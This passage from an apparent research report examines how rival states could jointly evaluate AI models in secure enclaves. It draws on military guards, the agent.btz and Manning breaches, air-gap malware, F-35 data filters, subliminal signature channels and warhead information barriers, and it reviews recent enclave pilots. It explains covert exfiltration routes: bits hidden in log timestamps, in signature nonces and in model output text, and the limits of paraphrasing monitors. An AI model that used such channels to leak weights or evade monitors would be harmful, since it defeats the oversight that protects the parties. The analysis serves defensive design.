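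Blocking a result would still leak a little information. With a score in steps of 0.01, the outside world would see one of 102 outcomes instead of 101, which raises the maximum leak only from 6.66 to 6.67 bits per run. A state could also block every result it disliked, which is a more serious danger. In response, the parties could agree in advance that each filter must pass a long list of sample results, and record which filter caused a disagreement.

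The baseline list could work similarly. Each state would keep its own list, and they would use only equipment on both lists. Each could keep some of its tests secret, since neither would depend on the other's verdict. But every new version would need two approvals, and either state could delay its approval by evaluating slowly.

Security updates would be harder to manage. When someone finds a flaw in an American guard, the NSA can order agencies to act. No one could give that order to two rivals, and a state that had secretly found a flaw would have a reason to delay the repair. The parties could agree to stop using the machine as soon as either reported a flaw, and to restart it only when both had approved a repair. A state could then halt evaluations with false reports, so the agreement might require the reporting state to demonstrate the flaw on a spare copy of the machine. A guard that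 accepts only two counts and releases one score would need far fewer repairs than one that opens Office documents.

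## The 2008 Pentagon infection and other breaches that went around the boundary

A guard, however strict, checks only the data that people send through it. In the best-documented breaches of classified American networks, people carried the data on flash drives and CDs, so no guard received it. Failures of guards and separation kernels themselves are much harder to find in public records, partly because governments classify them.

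### The agent.btz infection

In October 2008, NSA analysts noticed a program on SIPRNet, the classified network that the Defense and State departments use for Secret material, trying to contact a computer outside the network. The program was agent.btz, a worm that copied itself from computer to computer. It had also infected JWICS, the network for Top Secret intelligence. The fullest public account is *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), which draws on interviews with two dozen officials and others with knowledge of the operation.

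The military keeps both networks apart from the public internet, but the worm crossed the gap on flash drives. An infected computer copied the worm to every drive plugged into it, and the drive then infected the next computer. Investigators thought someone in Afghanistan had probably used a drive at an internet café and later in a classified machine. They collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the first. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, gave a different origin in *Defending a New Domain* (2010), writing that the infection began with a laptop at a base in the Middle East.

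Carrying a file from an unclassified computer to a classified one breaks neither Bell-LaPadula rule, because those rules protect secrecy and let data flow upward. The worm could also have entered through a data diode pointing into the classified network, hidden in a file. The rules do forbid moving stolen documents back to an unclassified computer, but a computer cannot enforce them on a drive that someone carries out by hand.

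The military called the cleanup Operation Buckshot Yankee. Because the worm was sending requests for instructions, an NSA team wrote a program that replied with a shutdown command. The team drove a server to another agency's office to test the command, which worked. Technicians still had to take infected computers offline and reformat their disks. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, puts the cleanup at nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, who led Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

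Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had placed the worm on the drive. Some officers involved in the cleanup told Shachtman that the evidence was never clear, and the worm belonged to a family that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk. Officials suspected Russia, which denied involvement. The officials found no evidence that the worm had reached its controllers or delivered any secrets. The case is therefore better evidence of how easily a program can get into an isolated network than of how easily secrets can get out.

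In November 2008, Strategic Command banned flash drives throughout the Defense Department. Many officers in the field objected because they used the drives to move combat imagery and reports. Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010) called the ban unpopular and "potentially unenforceable". After 15 months the command allowed flash drives again for essential work, but only government-bought drives in computers that met its requirements. It insisted that this was not a repeal. The infection also strengthened the case for a single organization to defend military networks, and US Cyber Command began work in May 2010.

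### An authorized user with a CD

The ban on flash drives was still in force in January 2010, when Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, carried a CD out of a secure room. It held hundreds of thousands of classified reports, all of which she had permission to read.

Manning told the court-martial how ordinary the copying was (*US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning’s Statement for the Providence Inquiry*, 2013). The unit's computers often crashed and its network connection was unreliable, so analysts kept backups on rewritable CDs. Manning downloaded the reports from two databases, which took about a week each. To fit them on one disk, she compressed them with a program she had downloaded on the unclassified network and brought across on another CD. On January 8 she put the disk in a pocket, copied it to a personal laptop in her quarters, and returned it at the start of her next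 shift. In February she sent the files to WikiLeaks, a publisher of secret documents.

Other staff moved disks around too. A witness testified that the unit used CDs for files too large to email, including some for Iraqi forces, and did not always mark them properly (Freedom of the Press Foundation transcript, 2013).

Sytek, which built the RECON Guard, had argued in the 1980s that a spy would do better to carry secrets out by hand than to signal through the guard. Manning was not spying for a government, but the difference in capacity supports Sytek's argument. A CD holds about 700 million bytes. A covert channel running at 1 bit per second, the rate below which the Orange Book considered such leaks acceptable in most settings, would take almost 180 years to carry that much.

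WikiLeaks began publishing the reports in July 2010. Two Pentagon reviews then found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and that the department had little ability to detect unusual behavior on its classified networks. Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the Senate in their *Joint Statement for the Record* that SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 military users and that much of its data had little or no access control.

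In November 2010, Cyber Command ordered the armed services to disable writing to removable media on SIPRNet computers. The U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *ITA Notification* (2010) warned users that unauthorized transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks. By March 2011, about 12 percent of the machines could still write to such media, under controls such as designated kiosks that required two people. Security software on most of the others reported any attempt to write. The order remains in force. The inspection checklist in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026) requires writing to be off by default, and exceptions to have a list of approved people and written procedures.

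A network that supports combat operations apparently needs those exceptions because troops have to move data to allies' networks and to weapons. An evaluation enclave serves only one purpose, so it could operate without most of them.

### Malware built to cross air gaps

Attackers have also built tools specifically for isolated networks. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 toolsets known at the time. Every one was made for espionage, attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the air gap.

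Most of these toolsets first infect an internet-connected computer, often through an email attachment. When somebody plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware adds hidden code to the drive. The code runs when the drive is plugged into an isolated computer, either by exploiting a flaw in Windows or because a user opens an infected document. It then collects files and hides them on the drive, and the first computer sends them to the attacker when the drive comes back. About half the toolsets can only bring data out, while the rest can also carry commands in. A few use no internet connection and seem to depend on an accomplice at the site.

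Attackers could still use USB drives to breach isolated systems after the survey. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later ESET finding that a group called GoldenJackal had used them to steal data from isolated European government systems at least three times.

Academic researchers have demonstrated many subtler ways to send data across an air gap, such as signalling through fan noise or flashing indicator lights. ESET found no confirmed use of such a method in a real attack and advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. That advice is good for most organizations, but ESET's finding is weaker evidence about what a rival state would do in a shared enclave, because attackers had little reason to use fan noise while USB drives worked. They would have more reason at a site where guards searched everyone and sealed the ports.

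ESET may also have missed some attacks. Security companies find new malware largely through reports from computers that run their products, and isolated computers do not send such reports. Several of the 17 toolsets had operated for years before anyone exposed them.

### Audits of guards and connections

The public record contains much less about guards. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, was still researching techniques and tools for testing cross-domain solutions in fiscal year 2017. The next year it sponsored assessments of them, which it said were classified. By fiscal 2023, guards had been in service for about 30 years. That year, after reviewing how the armed services had installed cross-domain solutions, DOT&E saw a need for further evaluation of how well they would survive cyberattacks.

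Other audits covered the access points to SIPRNet, which matter because a guard between two networks offers little protection if the wrong people can get onto the more secret one. *Navy Needs to Improve Logical and Physical Controls Protecting SIPRNET Access Points* (December 2014) states its main conclusion in its title. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) checked whether the Army, Navy and Air Force had corrected such problems. Nextgov's *Problems with Pentagon’s Classified Data Access Could Put Lives at Risk* (2019) reported that weaknesses in managing access continued.

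Defense contractors have similar trouble. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 recorded 815 violations. Nearly 60 percent of the violations involved classified information on an unclassified system, or roughly one such spill for every ten reviews. It is unclear from these figures how many of the spills, if any, passed through a guard.

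### Published flaws in kernels and added software

In 2019, public databases of software flaws listed several in version 5.0.4 of INTEGRITY, an operating system from Green Hills, which also makes INTEGRITY-178B. The flaws were in a shell, a program for typing commands to the computer, which users could reach over a network through the old Telnet protocol. The shell was an added component from Interpeak, not part of the kernel.

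Two of the flaws came from the same programming mistake. The shell passed user-controlled text to a standard printing function, which treats certain codes in the text as instructions. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-7715*, a user could put such codes in the login greeting and make the shell print memory addresses. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-7711* (2019) describes the same technique using an undocumented command that sets the shell's prompt. Memory addresses help an attacker aim a further attack, though they are not secrets in themselves.

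A more serious flaw could provide that attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-7713* (2019) explains that some prompts, such as one displaying the computer's network address, could overflow the memory set aside for them and crash the shell or corrupt its memory. The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10.

On a partitioned system, the kernel should confine an intruder who takes over the shell to the shell's partition. How much this helps depends on the configuration. Administrators often want a maintenance shell to inspect or restart other programs, and if they give it those permissions, the kernel will let an intruder use them too.

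These entries concern a separate product from INTEGRITY-178, so they do not contradict Green Hills' statement that the main public list contained no INTEGRITY-178 flaws. They also do not show that kernels are free of flaws, since one of the seL4 flaws disclosed in 2026 was in the kernel's own cache management.

### What secrecy hides

GAO publicly lists its reports since September 2014 that it cannot release because they contain classified or controlled information. Agencies have strong reason to restrict a report on a faulty guard, since an enemy could learn from it where to attack.

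The breaches involving removable media were harder to hide than a guard failure would be. Strategic Command had to announce its ban to everyone in the department, and WikiLeaks published Manning's files. A few specialists can repair a guard without telling anyone else, so the public record cannot show whether guards fail less often than the rules about flash drives.

The lack of publicly known guard failures is weak evidence that guards are reliable. Suppose that 500 guards are in service and each fails once in ten years, for a total of 50 failures a year. If only one failure in 1,000 becomes public, the chance of a decade passing without a public case is about 60 percent.

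Secrecy would also put two rivals in unequal positions. American officials could consult the classified record before agreeing to use a guard, while their Chinese counterparts would see only the public record. The Chinese side would have good reason to insist on its own tests, or on a device so simple that its past record hardly matters.

### Maintenance, updates, logs and staff in a shared enclave

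An update to an enclave's software would probably arrive as the worm did in 2008, on something a person carries in. Both parties could check the update's hash before loading it, as they would for the original software. They could also fit the enclave with a read-only disc drive. Malware could still get in on a disc, but it could not use the drive to copy data out. If the parties kept every disc under joint seal, they could later trace an infection to its source, which the Pentagon never managed to do with its thousands of flash drives.

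Repairs are harder to control because a technician's diagnostic laptop normally reads from the machine as well as writing to it. The parties could ban such laptops, remove any maintenance shell and replace a faulty machine with a spare that both had inspected. The faulty machine could not leave the site with its memory and storage intact, so the owner could not return a broken part for a refund.

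Both sides would want logs, since the Pentagon's reviews blamed poor monitoring for part of its trouble. But a log that leaves the enclave is another output, and it can leak far more than the score. Some systems respond to a crash by saving a copy of their memory, which could include test questions and pieces of the model. Even a plain list of events can leak data. If entries record the time to a millionth of a second, a rigged program that controls the last six digits can hide almost 20 bits in each one, so a thousand entries could carry more than 70 encryption keys of 256 bits. The detailed logs should therefore stay inside the enclave, and the result checker could release a few agreed facts, such as whether the run finished.

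As with the Pentagon's two-person kiosks, each side could have one person present whenever anyone touches the machines. They could watch each other's hands but not what a computer writes to a disk, so this rule works best where the hardware cannot write to removable media. Searches at the door would also matter, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a trillion bytes, enough for the weights of a large AI model.

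Neither searches nor guards at the enclave can stop a party's own employees from leaking its secrets elsewhere. An engineer at the model owner's company with full permission to read the weights, as Manning had for the leaked files, could copy them before they reached the site. If the weights then appeared abroad, the model owner would probably suspect the evaluator. The sealed discs and internal logs might show that nothing had left the enclave by a known route, but they could not rule out a route that nobody had thought of.

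## Guards between allies and devices between rivals: the F-35 and warhead inspection

The NSA has authority over guards used inside the US government. When a link joins two governments, neither can order the other to accept a filter. The countries that bought the F-35 fighter had this problem with the United States, an ally that also supplied their aircraft. Arms inspectors have faced a harder version since the 1970s, because they need measurements from equipment that a rival may have altered.

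### The F-35's data filter

Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, also built the computer system that supports it, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). Crews use ALIS to plan missions, order spare parts and work through repairs. It sends data to Lockheed and the Pentagon's F-35 program office, which use the data to predict when parts will wear out. According to TWZ's *Foreign F-35 Users Spend Millions*, the data crews download after a flight can also include the aircraft's route, video and the positions of radars.

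Foreign partners in the F-35 program feared that the United States could see when and where they flew. At least two threatened to leave the program or stop sending data, according to internal Pentagon documents quoted in Defense News' *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (2019). Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the program, replied that no partner had ever told him so. The documents trace the complaint to an Australian security review in 2013. The Pentagon did not record it as a serious deficiency until December 2016, and the documents describe the US armed services as "ambivalent" about it.

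Some partners started work on their own protections. Australia was planning an interim product, while Italy and Norway set up a shared software laboratory at an Air Force base in Florida. FlightGlobal reported that the US government planned to hire Lockheed, without competition, to study a "sovereign data gateway".

In August 2018 the Pentagon ordered a filter from Lockheed under the name Sovereign Data Management. *Local Navy Contract Awards*, a reprint of the official notice, gives the price as $26.1 million. The foreign partners, who wanted to limit Lockheed's access, paid the full amount, according to TWZ.

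By June 2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had the filter, which DOT&E's report for that fiscal year called a "limited" capability. A country could block, delay or pass its structured data, and could remove certain parts of messages about the engine. Delaying data can be enough to protect a short-lived secret. For example, an air force could hold back its flight records until an operation was over, then release them for maintenance planning.

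The next version was supposed to separate releasable from non-releasable content inside every message. The program planned to include it in ALIS 3.6 in 2020, but dropped that release in September 2019 in favor of smaller updates. The ALIS section of DOT&E's next annual report does not mention the filter, and it is unclear whether partners ever received the new version.

The Pentagon also planned to replace ALIS by the end of 2022 with ODIN, a new system led by the program office. In 2026 GAO said ALIS had been "renamed" ODIN. Lockheed remains the supplier. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026) reports a $47.6 million order for work that includes the transition to ODIN.

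### Who controlled the filter

Each country chooses what to block, but only from the options in Lockheed's software. Lockheed guards the ALIS code closely and distributes software updates through ALIS. A partner therefore has to trust that Lockheed's filter blocks what it is set to block. As of 2018, only Israel had secured the right to fly its F-35s independently of ALIS and to add its own software.

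It is unclear who certified the filter, but a related product shows how the United States handles such approvals. Owl Cyber Defense's *XD Guardian Enables Secure Data Transfer for Coalition Aircraft* describes a guard for unnamed American-made aircraft. Export restrictions left buyers outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, without an approved guard, so Owl worked with the NSA and the aircraft's manufacturer on a new one that shares no code with the approved American guards. A foreign buyer who takes it apart learns nothing directly about the code that protects US networks, but still depends on an American company and an American approval.

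Partners who block too much data harm their own fleets, because they may have to make extra inspections and Lockheed has a harder time supplying parts on time. They also have to share some information regardless. If a component lasts 100 flight hours and a country orders 30 replacements in a month, Lockheed can infer about 3,000 hours of flying. A filter cannot hide that without blocking the order, just as the air base's guard could not hide how much fuel the planners needed.

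Disconnecting from ALIS entirely is another option, but it may not work. The program office said the aircraft could operate for up to 30 days without a connection. DOT&E recommended testing this in 2019 and was still asking the program to schedule a demonstration a year later.

The program continued despite these limits. 19FortyFive reports that Lockheed delivered a record 191 aircraft in 2025, up from the previous record of 142, despite growing international concern about data sovereignty. The partners' acceptance of Lockheed's filter is understandable because they already relied on the company's software to keep their aircraft flying, so the filter gave the company little more power over them.

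### Separate networks for allies

The F-35 filter dealt with one system and one main recipient, but the Pentagon wants its command networks to let every approved ally see and act on data from every other ally's systems. It planned to use *data-centric security*, in which each file carries tags that determine who may open it, wherever it is stored. A map could be tagged so that British officers could open it but Norwegian officers could not, even if both used the same network.

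The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) found progress toward this aim, but allies still received classified information over separate networks. When the Pentagon issued its plan in March 2022, it had no standard method for assessing the risks of such a network and authorizing it. A committee approved a method during the evaluation. The inspector general also recommended common standards for the tags and asked the Air Force to define what the first usable version of its connecting system had to do. The approach might conflict with the Pentagon's existing rules on sharing information with foreign partners.

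Separate networks are clumsy, but they require less of the participants. A tag protects a file only if every computer that handles the file reads the tag correctly and enforces it, whereas a country with no connection to the network cannot open the file even if the tag is wrong. Three years into its plan, the Pentagon was still relying on separate networks among allies who wanted to share, and rivals would have more reason to do the same.

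### Simmons and the missile silos

The United States and the Soviet Union had no supplier they both trusted. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, learned how much this mattered when he examined a proposed monitoring system in 1978.

According to Simmons (1998), *The history of subliminal channels*, the system was meant to show the Soviets how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. In the design described by ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2018), each silo would contain a sealed unit with sensors, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When the Soviets sent a query, the unit would reply "missile" or "no missile" and attach an authenticator, a number computed from the reply. If the agreed limit was 100 missiles, no more than 100 units should answer "missile". Only the Americans would know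 which unit was in which silo.

The authenticator had to be a digital signature that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. The Americans could read the reply, so they could confirm that it contained only the agreed answer. But a Soviet module computed the signature, and Simmons realized that the signature could carry a hidden message. He later called this a *subliminal channel*.

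Telling 1,000 silos apart takes just under 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). A module that could hide 10 bits in its signature could therefore identify its silo, provided the Soviets had given it a way to determine its location. The Americans would see a correct answer with a valid signature, while the Soviets would learn which silo to target.

ScienceBlogs could not reconstruct Simmons's original method from his account, but a signature scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 shows how such a channel can work. The signer has two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n*. A signature *s* on a message *m* is valid if

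*s*² mod *n* = *m*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Take *p* = 7, *q* = 11 and *n* = 77, and let the message be the number 4. Four different signatures are valid: 2, 9, 68 and 75. Squaring any of them and dividing by 77 leaves a remainder of 4. With a realistic *n* of several hundred digits, only someone who knows *p* and *q* can find the signatures, but anyone can check them.

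The signer's choice among four valid signatures carries two bits, so a module could name its silo in five messages. That is about the size of the first subliminal channels, which according to Simmons held only a couple of bits. Later schemes leave room for far more. The Digital Signature Algorithm, a US standard since 1994, uses a fresh secret number *k* for every signature, and part of the signature is

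*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*

Here *h* is a hash of the message, *x* is the signing key, *q* is now a public prime and *r* is the other part of the signature. Anyone who knows *x* can compute *k* = *s*⁻¹(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*. The builder of a rigged module knows *x*, so the module can use a secret message as *k*. In the original standard *k* had 160 bits, enough to name 16 silos in a single signature. The result looks like any other signature to the host, who does not know *x*.

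The NSA thought Simmons's attack was possible in theory but easy to prevent in practice. One way to prevent it is to use a scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature. If the host checks each signature before sending it, the module can't hide information in its choice of signature. The module could still signal by answering late or not at all, so the host would also need to send replies at fixed times.

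The United States never used the system, because of its cost. Some of the background is doubtful. A ScienceBlogs reader objected that the SALT II treaty, the supposed reason for the system, did not require the Minuteman reductions in the story, and the missile may have been the later MX. The mathematics is the same for either missile.

If an enclave's processor signs a "pass" or "fail" result to prove where it came from, a subliminal channel in the signature could defeat the one-bit limit on the result. Current processors sign with relatives of the Digital Signature Algorithm that use a new secret number, *k*, of 256 bits or more for each signature. If the signing hardware is rigged, a single signed "pass" could carry a whole encryption key to anyone who knows the signing key. The parties therefore have to count the signature as part of the output.

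### Authentic data from a doubtful sensor

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons assumed that both the host and the monitor might cheat, and that third parties might also have to judge whether the host had broken the treaty. These assumptions rule out simple secret-key authentication, because a monitor that holds the sensor's key can forge a violation, and a third party can't tell who produced the message. The sensor's data also needs protection against retransmission, since the host could otherwise record a "no missile" reply and resend it after a missile arrived.

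The paper assumes a working data system and deals only with manipulation of the data. A signature can be valid even when the measurement is false, so the sensor needs its own protection. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the stations that listen for nuclear explosions handle this. The equipment sits in a locked vault or cabinet with a switch that detects intrusion, and the station reports the state of the switch along with its data. Analysts also compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network, so if a host faked quiet data at one station during an earthquake, the other stations' records would contradict it.

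A seismic station's readings need not be secret, so the host can let everyone see them, and many instruments can observe the same event. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead has neither advantage.

### Information barriers

According to the Los Alamos paper *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Measurement Systems*, most treaty monitoring requires the monitor to verify the host's declaration about an item without observing any sensitive information.

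A warhead's plutonium emits neutrons and gamma rays that pass through a container. A detailed gamma-ray spectrum shows which isotopes are inside, but it can also reveal design features. An *information barrier* combines hardware, software and procedures to hide the measurement and display only a result, usually a green light for yes or a red one for no.

Designers have used two kinds of test. An *attribute* test checks for general properties. The system that Russia built for the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checked whether an item contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it. Any item with these properties would pass, even if it did not come from a warhead. A *template* test compares the item with a reference warhead. It is much harder to cheat,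 but both parties must believe the reference is genuine, and somebody has to store the template, which is itself secret.

Even a yes-or-no display can leak a secret if the inspector can change the question. Suppose the host discloses only that a warhead contains less than 8 kilograms of plutonium. An inspector free to set the threshold could ask whether it contains more than 4 kilograms, then more than 2 or 6, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten answers would give the mass to within 8 grams. The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds before the first measurement.

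Four projects took these ideas furthest toward use:

| Project | What the device checked | Main safeguard | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET, Brookhaven National Laboratory | Gamma-ray spectrum | A computer with no permanent memory, so that switching it off erased the data | Prototype and demonstrations |
| TRIS, Sandia | Match with a reference template | A trusted processor and a protected template | Prototype |
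| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Plutonium, its grade and its mass | An open mode for testing with unclassified material and a secure mode that showed only lights | Demonstration of the Russian-built system in Sarov in 2009 |
| UK–Norway Initiative, from 2007 | Gamma rays characteristic of the declared material | Joint design from simple parts | Prototypes and joint exercises |

No treaty inspection has used such a device on a warhead. The Russian-built system was not ready for its demonstration until seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended, and the IAEA never began the inspections the system was meant for.

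### Trusting equipment that the other side has handled

The host fears the device will store or transmit the measurement, while the inspector fears it has a hidden switch that turns on the green light. Arms-control specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. These checks conflict because an inspector who examines the device could plant a transmitter in it, and a host who then takes it back could add a switch.

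Joint design removes some of the suspicion, since both sides know what each part is for. Britain and Norway tried this. Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain is not allowed to help it acquire any, so Britain had to keep its warhead secrets from Norway. In their first exercises they swapped roles, which let them practise without putting a real secret at risk. Norway played the nuclear-armed host, with a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt, and Britain played the inspector. But the two countries are allies, and neither had a strong motive to sabotage the prototype.

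Random selection helps protect against tampering after the parties agree on the design. In the Los Alamos procedure, the parties randomly select a measurement system, test it together and then use it for the visit. Some steps reassure the host, others reassure the monitor, and the random selection is meant to reassure both.

Random selection makes undetected cheating unlikely. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes five of the others home to dismantle. If the host has altered one device, it has a one in ten chance of being used for the measurement and a one in two chance of being found. If the host alters two, the chance of cheating undetected falls to about 9 percent, and the chance of discovery rises to 78 percent. The inspector cannot take home the device that measured the warhead, because it may still hold secret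 data, but can take the others because they have never been near a warhead.

This reasoning assumes that the inspector would recognize an altered device when dismantling it, and that an altered device would differ from the rest. If the chip factory put the same trapdoor into every processor, all ten devices would match and all would be unsafe.

Such a trapdoor is harder to hide in a simple, old processor. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, fewer than the chips the CIA planned to examine under magnification for the RECON Guard, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit from photographs. A chip made in the 1980s is also unlikely to contain a trapdoor meant for a warhead inspection decades later, though the parties would still have to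 check that nobody had put a modern chip into an old package. The prototype showed that such a processor is fast enough for the job, but it did not show whether two governments would accept it.

Other researchers have tried to avoid recording the secret. In 2014, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the inspector fires neutrons through the warhead at detectors filled with tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Suppose a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 3,000 bubbles in one detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 7,000. After the measurement it shows about 10,000, and so does every other detector, so the inspector learns nothing about the design from the totals. A fake would produce the wrong total in at least one detector. To stop the host from adjusting the preloads to suit a fake, the inspector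 decides at random which set of detectors goes behind the item being inspected and which goes behind a reference warhead. A team at Princeton tested the idea in 2016 on patterns of metal cubes.

R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes a related method that Sandia worked on. Two objects are placed around one detector, and a rotating mask makes the pattern from one the negative of the pattern from the other. If the objects match, the patterns cancel and the inspector sees a steady signal. Both methods require the inspector to trust a reference warhead instead of a computer, and the inspector may have to choose that warhead at random from a deployed missile.

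### Why testing cannot settle the matter

These measures reduce the chance of a hidden flaw, but there is no accepted method for proving that a complicated electronic system has none. Testing cannot provide that proof. If a rigged device turned on the green light whenever it received one particular 64-bit signal, a tester trying a billion signals per second would need about 580 years to try them all. The signal could also arrive by a route the tester had not considered, such as small changes in the power supply.

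Inspecting the chip is more promising but remains an unsolved problem for modern hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design as an open research challenge. Even if the chip matched perfectly, the design itself could contain a flaw. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, takes the strictest position and treats any chip that a party did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection.

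That position would have been impossible for the F-35's buyers, who wanted the aircraft but could not build its computers. They could tolerate a filter they could not fully check because the most likely harm was that an ally would learn more than they wished about how they flew. In warhead inspection, by contrast, a rigged device could reveal a nuclear power's warhead designs or lead an inspector to accept an empty container as a weapon awaiting destruction.

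An enclave for AI evaluations would be harder than a warhead inspection in one respect. In an inspection only the warhead is secret, so both parties can read all the code in the information barrier. In the enclave most of the code is secret too, and the model cannot run on simple chips, so old processors and random selection would help mainly with the result checker. A 6502 processor could count the passes in a 1,000-question test in a fraction of a second, and each state could dismantle as many spare boards as it liked. If representatives of both states watched in the room for a green or red light, the result would need no signature, so no one could hide ten bits in an authenticator.

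## Enclave pilots and treaty-verification designs for AI

A large AI model cannot run on chips simple enough for both parties to inspect fully. Some developers and researchers therefore rely on the enclaves that chip makers already sell. Others assume that rival states will never trust the same chip, so they design systems in which each side's computer checks the other's work.

### The 2024 trial with stand-ins

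In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the AI company Anthropic ran an evaluation in an enclave with nothing secret in it. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's tests. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the aim was to find out whether two organizations could agree on a computation, not to test the enclave's defenses.

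Anthropic and AISI each kept their material on their own server and offered the other a mock version with invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using the mock versions, and staff on both sides read and approved it. The enclave then fetched the real material, ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. It ran on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

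With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the material, run the program and return the result. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the program.

The trial used no guard, diode or separation kernel. Its closest military counterpart is the approval process for a guard that connects two officials' networks, since either side could refuse. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues also left for later the leaks that might arise if an observer timed the messages exchanged by many AI chips.

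### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such evaluations with real secrets on both sides. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's answers.

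The technical report by Trask and colleagues shows how much of the system came from Google:

| Part | Supplier | Could the evaluator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and AI chip | Intel and Nvidia | Only through the makers' certificates |
| Cloud computer | Google | Only through the enclave's fingerprint |
| Operating system | Google | The source code is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy |
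| Signing and verification of the fingerprint | Google | No, the evaluator relied on Google's services |
| Model-serving code | Google | Only in part |
| Software for submitting and approving code | OpenMined | Yes, the source code is public |

Google operated the cloud, owned the model and vouched for the fingerprint, so if it were dishonest, it could have approved a false fingerprint without Intel's help.

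The team could not fully apply its list of approved functions to hidden code, because Google's serving code contained too many proprietary functions and rewriting them would have taken too much engineering. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

The model server and the evaluation software ran in the same virtual machine and communicated through Unix domain sockets, which let programs on one computer exchange messages without a network. Trask and colleagues describe no separate partitions for the two. The enclave's memory encryption would not have kept them apart, because it protects the whole virtual machine from the outside. Any separation inside depended on an ordinary operating system instead of a separation kernel.

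No guard limited the output either. The model's answers left the enclave as encrypted free text that Google could not read, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. If AVERI's code had been able to reach the weights, it could have hidden pieces of them in that text. A single 1,000-character answer could hold 25 encryption keys. Google's main protection was its right to review AVERI's code before approving the run.

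These compromises were reasonable for AVERI and Google. AVERI mainly wanted to keep its prompts out of Google's training data, and Google would have risked its reputation by stealing them. The pilot therefore shows that two cooperative organizations can protect real secrets from carelessness and casual misuse. It provides little evidence about what would happen if one party were a hostile state.

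Other researchers have put something closer to a guard inside an enclave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which a language model acts as monitor and paraphraser for other models. This model comes from a different vendor than the ones it supervises. The NSA similarly wants a guard's filters to come from different suppliers, but the designers' reason was to avoid bias in their experiments. Paraphrasing could destroy a message hidden in the choice of synonyms, which the officer reviewing the ACCAT Guard's replies would have missed, but it could not remove a message carried by the meaning. Two rivals would also have to agree on whose paraphraser to trust.

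### RAND's data center for one owner

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the research organization RAND, proposes a data center that draws far more on the military record. Engineers would divide the facility into strictly separated zones, connect them with data diodes where possible, and use formally verified protocols for traffic between zones. They would also leave out every unnecessary feature and apply formal methods to the most critical components.

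The design aims at Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels for protecting AI models, and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Its users would have to accept limited outside connections, fixed software and little physical access. RAND therefore recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response, not for AI services in general.

Those restrictions would matter less in an evaluation, because both parties would want the software to stay fixed. RAND says builders could use proven technologies today, but its next step is detailed design and prototyping.

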